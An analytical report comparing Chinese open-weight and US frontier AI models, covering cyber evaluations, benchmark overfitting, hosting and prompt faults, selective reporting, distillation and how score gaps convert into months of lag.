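| AISI's narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| The Last Ones, distance reached | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones, distance reached | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 months |
| The Last Ones, first complete attack | Kimi K3 | About 3 months |
| CAISI's cyber rating | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
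| ExploitBench, approaching Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch's Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, or 4 to 5 from announcement |

Lyptus Research estimated from 291 tasks that open models trailed the best closed models by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The length of tasks that leading models could complete had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks more than three times as long when it was allowed to process five times as much text, so the amount of text allowed can matter as much as the choice of model.

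The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

These estimates may already be out of date. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved a harder range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models, so the results don't yet show how far Chinese models trail the newest US ones.

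### Secrecy, task length and subject

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 allow a comparison of public and non-public tests. The table shows the US leads over GLM-5.2 on the two cyber tests alongside those on SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, all in log-odds. The figures for PortBench and ExploitBench are approximate because both tests give partial credit.

| Test | Access | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview | Average |
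|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| CTF-Archive (cyber) | Public | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | Public | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| PortBench (software) | Not public | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The average lead is widest on the non-public test but also wide on the two public cyber tests. GPT-5.5's lead is about four times as large on CTF-Archive as on SWE-bench Verified, although anyone can download both.

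Secrecy can't explain that difference, but overfitting still could. Developers can prepare for any public test but have more reason to prepare for one whose scores they advertise. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 for SWE-bench Verified and ignored ExploitBench, then ExploitBench would work like an unseen test, and overfitting would explain the wider gap there. GLM-5.2 could equally have been weak at cyber work because Z.ai had not yet concentrated on it. The rapid improvement in GLM-5.3, including on Irregular's scenarios, fits that explanation well.

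Task length has a more consistent effect. In AISI's study, both Chinese models lagged further behind on the simulated network than on the narrow tasks. The difference was about three months for GLM-5.2 and more than two months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 also tended to start Irregular's scenarios well but not finish them, which fits the same pattern. But AISI had few simulated networks, and neither study tests whether the models would lag as much on long tasks that developers could download.

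There is no consistent sign that Chinese models lag more in cyber than in other subjects. On CAISI's ratings, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. Epoch's figures show the opposite pattern, with a lag of six to seven months in cyber compared with an average of four months for open-weight models in general earlier in 2026. If Epoch counted its cyber lag from October, starting the count at GLM-5.3's announcement instead would remove most of that difference.

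## Other reasons for a low score on an unseen test

A Chinese model can compare less well with US models on an unseen test than on a public one without having overfitted to the public one. The unseen test may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, or US companies may have had access to its questions. Other possible causes are faults in how a host runs the model, test settings that favor one side's models, developers' choice of which scores to publish, and ability that is real but narrow. Technical faults mostly make Chinese models look weaker than they are, and evaluators can catch many of them with public questions. Narrow ability is harder to distinguish from overfitting because both lower a model's score on unfamiliar work.

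### Faults in hosting

An open-weight model can score low because the company hosting it runs it badly. The developer's own service is a natural reference for how the model should perform, but evaluators with private questions often avoid it because other hosts promise better data security. Epoch AI ran four Chinese models and OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond through various hosts, and every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished answers, and others set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. One host never received the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model scored the same at all three reasoning levels.

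The hosts did noticeably worse with the new GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. Hosting faults are most likely when a model has just come out, which is also when evaluators want to test it. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, but it normally clears such errors before publishing a score, so its published results should be less affected.

Moonshot AI had the same problem with Kimi K2 Thinking. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks each word. The company also found a large gap on one benchmark between its own service and an outside host, and then similar differences at many other hosts. Moonshot has an interest in blaming hosts for low scores, but Epoch's experiment supports its explanation.

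Hosting faults nearly always lower a score. If an evaluator uses the developer's service for the public test and another host for the private one, only the open-weight models change hosts, and most of those are Chinese. A faulty host can then lower their private scores, which looks like overfitting. Running both tests through one host removes much of the bias. The evaluator can also test an American open-weight model on that host, since a faulty host should lower its score too.

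### Why a correct quiz score is not enough

The standard check is to run a public benchmark and compare the score with the developer's. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, and for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. It ran both models on its own servers, which rules out mistakes by an outside host but not faults in the software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a fault in vLLM, a program for running open-weight models. To get reliable tool calls from Kimi K2, users needed corrected versions of its chat template, the file that formats messages and tool descriptions for the model.

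A GPQA question needs one answer and no tools, so a fault in tool calls doesn't affect the score. Other faults may be too small to notice on GPQA. If a fault ruins 1% of a model's responses, its GPQA score falls by about one point, which is less than the two-point standard error on CAISI's result for GLM-5.2. An agent that takes 50 steps has a 61% chance of avoiding the same fault throughout. Agents can recover from many errors, so the real loss would be smaller than that figure implies, but it could still be much larger than on GPQA.

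Moonshot's own checks include AIME 2025 and a separate test of tool calls. The long answers in AIME 2025 expose faults that short benchmarks miss. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the tool-call test, which sends a fixed set of prompts to another host and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's service. The test uses no private questions, so an evaluator can run it before a private agent benchmark.

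CAISI's AIME check gives some assurance about GLM-5.2's long answers, but neither model's check covered tool use. SWE-benchVerified would have been a natural way to check it, but CAISI's scores on that benchmark are low even for US models, so a mismatch would have proved little. PortBench allows longer runs, in which accumulated errors could lower scores more. A serving fault might also explain part of the 15-point difference between CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 score for V4 Pro and the ARC Prize Foundation's.

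### Prompts, interfaces and number precision

GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. With the prompt, the model averaged about 97% on three public tests. A fall of 5 to 10 points from that level is 1.1 to 1.7 in log-odds, several times the example threshold of 0.3. However, log-odds are unreliable for scores this close to 100%.

The prompt asks for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence score but gives no mathematical help, so some of the lost marks may have been correct answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Developers can look for the best prompt for a public benchmark but not for one they have never seen. Using the recommended prompt only on the public test would therefore add to the apparent drop on the unseen test. The evaluator can check for this by running both tests with and without the prompt. If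 the prompt helps just as much on new questions, the gain isn't overfitting, though users who don't know about the prompt won't get that gain.

Prompts matter less on some tests. When Epoch varied the prompt and the randomness setting for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance with only 198 questions. The interface can matter far more. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of tool-using agents, between its own interface and the standard one that most hosts offer. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Settings of this kind also caused GLM-5.3's misleadingly low first score of 3.8% on ExploitBench in the Japanese institute's tests.

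Hosts can save memory by storing a model's parameters with fewer bits per number, which may make the model less accurate. CAISI used an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit one because Z.ai appeared to serve the 8-bit version to its own customers. The matching GPQA and AIME scores suggest that this did little harm, at least on those tests. If a host compresses a model further than its developer does, test scores would understate the model's ability, and more so on long answers if small errors accumulate. Repeating some of the private tasks at higher precision would show whether precision affects the scores.

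### Token budgets and agent software

Evaluators limit how many tokens (pieces of words) an agent can process. CAISI counts each output token in full and each new input token at 23%, then adds 2% of all input, including text the model rereads. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens, receives 300,000 new ones and reads 10 million in total has used 369,000 weighted tokens. The limit is 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified and 1 million on PortBench.

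A model that reasons at greater length reaches a test's limit on text sooner. scaling01 judges that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than US models, so a tight limit would probably make it look worse on long tasks. Evaluators can check whether a limit matters by raising it, and they need to do this for each test because the effect varies. A higher limit on tool calls doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's score on MathArena's programming puzzles, but allowing 20 times as much text did not change the result of AISI's cyber comparison.

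The program that runs the agent and gives it tools can matter just as much. Epoch found that changing this program moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Developers often publish scores they got with their own programs. According to NVIDIA's model page, DeepSeek used its own agent program, at maximum reasoning effort, to test the August version of V4 Pro on public coding benchmarks. CAISI instead ran every model with the same generic agent.

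Using CAISI's results for both the public score and the PortBench score keeps the agent software the same. Any remaining bias could go in either direction, because Anthropic and OpenAI also have their own agent programs, and a generic one may lower their models' scores too. Running both tests with two different agents would help, since an overfitted model should do relatively worse on PortBench with either one.

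### Safeguards on US models

CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for its capability tests. These safeguards are separate from the model and block dangerous requests. The models could still refuse requests if they had learned to in training. GLM-5.2 has no such safeguards when users host it themselves, and it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

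Turning off the safeguards makes the US lead in cyber larger than ordinary customers would see. This is still the right way to measure ability, because a blocked request would otherwise count as a failed task. When evaluators can't turn them off, refusals lower the US scores and make the Chinese lag look too short. Evaluators could make this bias visible by reporting the number of refusals alongside each score. The safeguards should matter little on mathematics or ordinary software repair, so they can't explain the gaps on PortBench.

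### Selective reporting

Developers can make a model look better than it is by publishing only its best results, even if the model hasn't overfitted to any test. Suppose a Chinese model trails a US model by an average of 0.3 in log-odds over many tests, and the gap varies between tests with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the developer publishes only the better half of the results, the model will appear to lead by about 0.1. On a typical new test it will trail by 0.3, and the difference of 0.4 will look like an extra loss on the new test.

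Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, 24 tested vision or agent skills. scaling01 points out that none tested cyber skills, long documents or serious mathematics. In early results from Epoch, K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. Results also vary between independent indices. By scaling01's calculation, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's. The two indices combine different tests in different ways, so the difference need not be due to overfitting.

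*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Four of the developers (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai) were Chinese, and the other seven were American or European. The table ranks benchmarks by a popularity score that combines how many developers and how many models used them.

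| Benchmark | Rank among Western developers | Rank among Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 8 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 2 | 30 |
| AIME 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| AIME 2024 | 4 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7 | 2 |

Baack and colleagues found that 63% of the benchmarks were used by only one developer, which leaves developers plenty of room to choose favourable tests. The share was 70% within the Western group and 65% within the Chinese one, so Chinese developers were not unusual in this respect. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created. But Baack and colleagues could not see which results the developers left out, so their figures don't show who was more selective.

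The rankings suggest a further check. If developers train hardest for the tests they advertise, the extra loss for Chinese models should be larger when the public test is LiveCodeBench or MMLU-Pro than when it is AIME, which both groups favour equally.

The scores that developers publish are mostly accurate, at least on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI repeated the test for one model from each of eight developers and found no significant differences. DeepSeek had reported 71.5% for R1, and Epoch measured 71.7%. For GPT-5, the published score was 85.7% and Epoch's was 84.5%. These results are good evidence against invented scores but not against contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will do just as well in Epoch's test.

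Evaluators can keep selective reporting out of an overfitting test by choosing the public tests before seeing any results. A model that is good at the skills its developer advertises will keep its lead on unseen tests of those skills.

### Training on stronger models' outputs

Distillation can give a model real skills at low cost, but those skills may be narrower than the original model's. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch suggests that distilled models may do well on a particular set of benchmarks but worse in general. It gives the example of OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do badly on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

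DeepSeek's R1 and a much smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs show how easily such results can mislead.

| | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen model, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Difference in points | 24.3 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.96 |

In log-odds, the smaller model trails R1 by about the same amount on all three tests, even though it seems to have kept nearly all of R1's ability on MATH and lost much of it elsewhere. Epoch's estimates of the computing power saved are better evidence of uneven gains. On GPQA Diamond, distillation into Qwen2.5 models replaced several times as much initial training, while on MATH it replaced orders of magnitude more. However, part of the MATH gain may have been recall, because Qwen2.5 could recite MATH-500 questions.

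Distillation could also explain why GPT-5.4 mini lost as much ground on PortBench as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 did. If all three were trained heavily on the outputs of stronger models, they might share the same weakness on unfamiliar software tasks. The comparison with GPT-5.4 mini can't distinguish this explanation from overfitting. A better experiment would compare distilled and non-distilled models with known training methods and equal scores on a public test.

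It is unclear how much distillation contributed to today's leading Chinese models. Epoch notes that distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens of output, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But it argues that strong reasoning usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Interconnects judges that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3's ability.

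### Practice tasks and user data

Much of that reinforcement learning uses training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic grading. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes leading US labs paying very high prices for new environments, and the labs that follow them, often Chinese, buying the same ones later at a steep discount. The followers would then catch up on established tasks such as coding while trailing on newer ones such as accounting and law. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weak result on Surge's finance test fits this account.

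The evidence that Chinese labs rely on purchased data is mixed. In *Open models recap* (July 2026), Lambert and Brand recalled that on an April trip to China they were surprised by how little outside data the labs seemed to use. They had since heard of more purchases, and Brand doubted that the labs had told them everything.

US labs can buy practice tasks too, including ones that resemble private tests. *How to game the METR plot* argues that any lab could raise its METR time horizon by training on cyber and machine-learning tasks, which make up most of the test at some task lengths. It notes that OpenAI has openly targeted those skills in its Codex models. A US lead on a private test may therefore reflect more practice on the type of task it contains. If the lead is just as large on a public test of the same skill, the private test's secrecy isn't the cause.

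Chinese labs also have fewer users to learn from. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that US labs can use feedback from people doing real work in Claude Code and Codex, which should help their models handle unusual requests that benchmarks leave out. Qwen's billions of downloads don't give Alibaba the same feedback, because it doesn't see what people do with a model on their own machines. With fewer customers to serve, though, Chinese labs can use a larger share of their computing power for training.

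### Lambert's view of Chinese labs

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and used to work on the Olmo open models, believes Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than leading US labs. Chinese labs need to look close to the frontier to raise money and attract users. But Lambert calls it naive to think overfitting alone explains their standing, and he considers their models strong.

In Lambert's experience, closed models are more robust than open ones with similar scores, and open models need a fresh start more often during long sessions. In April, Lambert wrote that open models were very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 but did unexpectedly well on many obscure benchmarks. Chinese scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen sharply, but the lag on that test has barely changed. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Interconnects shortened its estimate of the overall lag from a debated 6–9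 months to perhaps 3–5 months.

Others who followed K3 disagreed about it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found it somewhat brittle and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to benchmarks at the expense of general ability. Brand, who used it for programming, found that it wrote simpler code than OpenAI's models but missed rare cases that they caught, and put it at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. That is close to its place on the Intelligence Index, which would be surprising if overfitting had greatly inflated its scores. Both accounts are personal impressions, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

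### Narrow ability and overfitting

A lab can focus on benchmarks without overfitting to them. If it trains its model mainly on coding, the model may do just as well on new coding tasks but badly on tax returns, which makes it narrow rather than overfitted. If a lab instead trains on copies of Terminal-Bench tasks, some of the gain will disappear on new tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's knowledge of hidden test rules suggests something like this. Lambert's "slightly more" could describe either kind of lab.

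Evaluators could distinguish an overfitted model from a narrow one by testing in stages, each further from the public benchmark. They would start with new questions of the same kind, then test the same skill in longer or less familiar tasks, and finally try other fields. An overfitted model should fall behind at the first stage, and a narrow one only at later stages.

The existing results cover only parts of this sequence, and for different models. Chinese models showed almost no extra loss on the July 2026 science olympiads, a first-stage test, but K3.1 Pro was not among them. Its score dropped on the altered coding tasks, also a first-stage test, but there is no US result to compare that drop with. Its large deficit on finance work comes from a later stage and could be due to narrow ability alone.

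Lowering the score on the affected benchmark corrects for overfitting, while adding tests from the neglected fields to the index corrects for narrowness. If an index already includes those fields, its estimate of the lag reflects some of the narrowness, and a further deduction would count the same weakness twice.

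## Turning the extra loss into months of lag

Dividing an extra loss by the amount the best US models gain each month on the same test converts it to months of lag. An extra loss of 0.3 in log-odds adds about three months to the lag on SWE-bench Verified. It adds less than one month on ARC-AGI-2, where US scores have risen much faster. The lag also depends on how the analyst measures it. Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind at launch on one index and about five on another, mostly because the dates of US progress differ between the two indices.

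### Threshold crossing

The simplest way to measure a lag is to pick a score, such as 40%, and count the time between the first US model to reach it and the first Chinese one. The WeirdML team's LessWrong analysis did this for closed and open models, usually with a threshold at every 5%. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. When the same two models crossed several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counted the pair only once.

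This method requires no assumptions about how scores relate to ability, but its results depend on who tested which models and when. If a benchmark leaves out the first Chinese model that would have reached a threshold, the lag looks too long. The first model to cross a threshold has also often scored a little above its true level by luck. Closed models get more chances to cross early this way because most benchmarks test more of them than open models.

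The method also tends to overstate how far behind the newest model is. A model that jumps from 10% to 40% crosses every threshold in between, and closed models may have passed the lowest of these long before. Kimi K2.5 produced a data point of about ten months' lag on ARC-AGI-2, although the first US model to match its score was only 6.6 months older. When a reader asked about this, the team replied that the ten months measured a gap that K2.5 had closed, and that K2.5 itself was less far behind. The team also agreed that a score of 40% for DeepSeek V4 Pro would give a lag of about five months at the highest thresholds it crossed and eight or nine months at lower ones.

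Private benchmarks may exaggerate the lag more than public ones, because they test fewer open models and so record larger jumps. The team tried to limit this by rejecting data points that an untested model would probably have changed a lot.

### The gap between private and public tests

The LessWrong analysis used 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. Open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. The results for Chinese open models alone were almost the same. The lag on both kinds of benchmark was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew. The team speculated that the lag was even longer on real work, because developers also train on the kinds of tasks in private benchmarks.

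The public and private benchmarks differ in where their scores come from as well as in secrecy, so overfitting may not be the only reason for the longer lag on the private ones.

| Source of scores | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One independent evaluator | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons |
| Mostly comparable, with caveats | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath (two tiers), ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, FictionLiveBench |
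| Largely developers' own or submitted scores | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | None |

Four of the nine public benchmarks rely largely on scores that developers or other outsiders supplied, and none of the private ones do. If developers of open models chose more flattering settings for their own tests, their models would have crossed the public thresholds too early, making the public lag too short even without overfitting.

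The private and public benchmarks also cover different subjects. Of the team's four benchmark categories, reasoning had the longest lag, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private. Open models may therefore trail by more on private tests because they are worse at reasoning puzzles, because developers couldn't prepare for the questions, or both. The analysis can't separate these causes, and the team thought it had too little data to say much about individual categories. Private tests don't always show a long lag, since Kimi K3 placed second on AA-Briefcase, only 37 days behind Claude Fable 5.

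Choosing the data points also involved judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 first decided which to accept, and the team overruled some of its decisions, always to add a point it had rejected. Each benchmark has six or seven points spread over several years, so the estimate of the current lag depends on only a few recent results.

The midpoints of the two ranges are four months apart. This gap is better treated as a rough upper limit on the effect of overfitting than as an estimate of it, because differences in subject, score sources and testing could all have contributed. Faulty hosting and US companies' access to private questions could also have lengthened the private lag.

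### Index methods

An index combines results from many tests, so it can compare models that were evaluated on different ones. CAISI and Epoch AI both use versions of item response theory, but CAISI works with individual questions and Epoch with whole benchmarks. Only Epoch gives each benchmark its own slope.

CAISI fits a straight trend line through models' abilities over time, using the models that beat every earlier model from their country, starting with OpenAI's o1. The lag is the horizontal distance between a Chinese model and the US line. CAISI can also compare a Chinese model's release date with that of a US model of similar ability, as it did with GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2.

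Epoch's index uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). A program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Because many different scales would fit equally well, the paper fixed the slope and difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. Epoch's published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

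The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue and examine where the predictions fail. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had concentrated on different skills.

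The same errors could help detect overfitting. If Chinese models consistently scored above their predicted scores on public benchmarks and below them on private ones, and US models did not, that would suggest extra overfitting. An analyst would have to compare benchmarks within the same subject, because a weakness in one field could otherwise produce the same pattern.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test results for which statisticians designed these methods. One obvious difference is the small number of test-takers. CAISI's general ratings use only 35 models, many from the same few companies.

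### Dividing by the pace of US progress

The basic conversion is:

extra months = extra loss ÷ US gain per month in log-odds

Both numbers should come from the same test. If a US and a Chinese model tie on the public test, the Chinese model's shortfall on the unseen test is (a_unseen / a_public)(g_Chinese − g_US), where a is a test's slope and g is the amount that overfitting adds to a public score. If US ability rises by r a month, US models gain a_unseen × r in log-odds on the unseen test. Dividing the shortfall by that gain leaves:

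extra months = (g_Chinese − g_US) / (a_public × r)

The slope of the unseen test doesn't affect the estimated lag in months, because a steeper slope makes the shortfall look bigger and US progress look faster in the same proportion.

The next table estimates the US pace from pairs of models. The first four rows use CAISI's scores and the last uses published ARC-AGI-2 scores.

| Test | Earlier US model | Later US model | Gain per month in log-odds | Months added by an extra loss of 0.3 |
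|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5, 63.0% | GPT-5.5, 81.0% | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4, 66.7% | Claude Opus 4.8, 87.1% | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5, 86.9% | GPT-5.5, 95.5% | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Opus 4, 78.8% | Claude Opus 4.8, 90.9% | 0.08 | 3.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grok 4, 16.2% | Claude Opus 4.6, 69.2% | 0.36 | 0.8 |

These rates are rough, partly because CAISI may have changed its test settings between reports. They still show that the same extra loss can mean a very different lag in months depending on the test. An extra loss of 0.3 adds little to the lag on a test where scores rise quickly, but on GPQA Diamond it could affect the lag more than the choice of index does.

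An extra loss on a test should be converted into months using the pace of progress on that test, not the pace on an index. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is 2.65 in log-odds on its scale. GPT-5.5's lead in log-odds was 0.4 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.5 on PortBench. The leads differ because CAISI's scale describes the chance of solving one question of a given difficulty, while a benchmark includes many questions that are too easy or too hard to separate the two models. If V4 was level with GPT-5, CAISI's scale implies a US gain of about 0.31 a month. Dividing a SWE-bench extra loss of 0.3 by that figure would give one month instead of nearly three.

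The lag in months also depends on the period used to measure the pace of US progress. Suppose a Chinese model's inflated score matches that of a US model from February. Its true match is an older US model, so the calculation should use the pace of US progress in the months before February, not after.

Converting the extra loss into months also scales its uncertainty. At 0.11 log-odds a month, an interval from −0.5 to 1.3 log-odds becomes one from about −5 to 12 months. A 30-question contest can therefore leave the correction less certain than the lag itself.

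### Two lags for Kimi K3

Shortly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, scaling01 calculated how far it lagged behind US models on two indices, using two methods for each. One method compared K3's release date with those of the US models scoring just above and below it. The other fitted trend lines for US and Chinese models. The table adds calculations from scores that Epoch AI published later, using data from 1 September.

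| Index | From neighbouring US models | From trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months (best estimate 1.5) | 2.9 months |
| Preliminary version of Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months (best estimate 5.3) | 6.1 months |
| Epoch's index, September data | 4.4 to 5.3 months (best estimate 4.9) | 5.1 months |

Even the trend-line figure of 5.1 months is uncertain. Epoch gives K3 a score of 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. On Epoch's US trend line, those limits correspond to lags of about 7.3 and 3.1 months. The Artificial Analysis figure also depends on which near-tied model K3 is matched with. Artificial Analysis described K3 as comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old at the time, and GPT-5.5, which was twelve weeks old.

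The two indices weight skills differently. scaling01 notes that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, whose makers choose the weights by hand. Epoch's index includes FrontierMath, where K3 did poorly. The Decoder reports that K3 scored about 39% on the benchmark's hardest tier, while some US models came close to 90%.

scaling01's own calculations are evidence against the idea that K3 was overfitted to the Artificial Analysis index and that Epoch's index exposed it. Before Epoch had any results for K3, scaling01 used the usual relationship between the two indices to predict that K3 would score 158.3 on Epoch's index, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0. Epoch's September figure is one point below the prediction, which is less than a month of US progress at the current rate of 14 points a year. The preliminary score of 155.5 was further below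 the prediction but still within the interval.

Even if K3 had scored 158.3, it would have been about 4.5 months behind on Epoch's list. Most of the difference between 1.5 and five months therefore comes from when US models reached each level on the two indices. One reason is that OpenAI's costly Pro models set several records on Epoch's index. Without them, K3's lag on the September data falls from 4.9 to 3.7 months.

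*On Kimi K3*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, so K3 was not a sudden leap on that index either.

### Current lag and time to catch up

These figures all look back to when US models had K3's level of ability. How long Chinese models will take to reach today's best US level is a separate question, and the answer depends on how fast they improve from now on. On an index with steady trends, the two calculations are:

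current lag = gap in points ÷ past US gain per month

time to catch up = gap in points ÷ future Chinese gain per month

If Chinese models are eight points behind and US models have gained 14 points a year, the current lag is about seven months. But if Chinese models gain only 10 points a year from now on, they will need almost ten months to reach the present US level, and US models will have improved by then.

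scaling01 made a forecast of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Epoch had not rated the model, so scaling01 estimated its score at 161. The trend for Chinese models reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's own faster trend gives 8.6 months. Counted from K3's launch in July 2026, the same forecast leaves about eight months to go, with a range of about 5 to 11. K3 could therefore be about five months behind by the first definition while Chinese models still needed about eight more months to match a US model that already existed. Reporting the 11 months as the current lag would roughly double it without any new evidence about K3.

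Projections further ahead depend even more on which index is used. In scaling01's trends, Chinese models overtake US ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's.

### Correcting a published lag

A published index may already include private tests, whose scores need no correction for overfitting to public questions. The correction should therefore apply only to the public part:

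corrected lag = published lag + (public share of the index × extra months on public tests)

Epoch's four-month estimate for January to May 2026 is a useful example because the science olympiads and the new coding tasks tested models from around the same period. The average extra loss was close to zero on the olympiads and 0.26 to 0.29 on the coding tasks. At the US pace of improvement on SWE-bench Verified, the extra loss on the coding tasks equals 2.4 to 2.7 months of lag. If 51 of Epoch's 59 benchmarks are public and all count equally, the public share is 86%.

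| Assumption about public tests | Extra months | Corrected lag |
|---|---|---|
| All resemble the science olympiads | 0 | 4 months |
| All resemble the new coding tasks | 2.4 to 2.7 | 6.1 to 6.3 months |
| Overfitting explains the whole private-public difference on LessWrong | 4 | 7.5 months |

The middle row is already pessimistic, because MiniMax M2.5 caused most of the extra loss on coding and an index covers many subjects besides coding. None of the rows includes sampling error, which is large for both tests.

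The equal weights are also only an approximation. Epoch's method gives more influence to benchmarks that provide more information about a model. Old public tests on which every leading model scores close to 100% provide very little, so private tests such as FrontierMath probably have more influence than equal weights would give them. Epoch AI's table of index values includes FrontierMath's private set alongside public tests such as OTIS Mock AIME. The preliminary score for K3 used only nine benchmarks, two of which were tiers of FrontierMath.

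In CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, public benchmarks carry about 70% of the weight on the nine reported tests, so only about 70% of any correction should apply. The other 30% comes from ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. ARC-AGI-2 was the only reported test of abstract reasoning, one of five equally weighted fields, and PortBench made up half of software engineering, another of the five. A lag measured only on a private benchmark, such as the 8 to 10 months in the LessWrong analysis, needs no correction of this kind.

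Epoch could avoid guessing the weights by refitting its index twice, once without the private benchmarks and once without the public ones. The difference between a Chinese model's two lags would show how much the lag depends on the type of benchmark, though the two sets would still need to cover the same subjects. The private-only index would also be noisy, because few Chinese models have been tested on many private benchmarks.

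The rule for deciding when a model has caught up can matter as much as overfitting. For the same five months of 2026, Epoch AI reports both a lag of four months and an average gap of eight index points. At 14 points a year, eight points is almost seven months. The four-month figure is shorter because Epoch treats near-ties leniently. Under the stricter rule that gave six months, the first two rows of the table would become 6 months and 8.1 to 8.3 months. Anyone who corrects a lag should therefore state which rule they used, because corrected and uncorrected figures are comparable only under the same rule.

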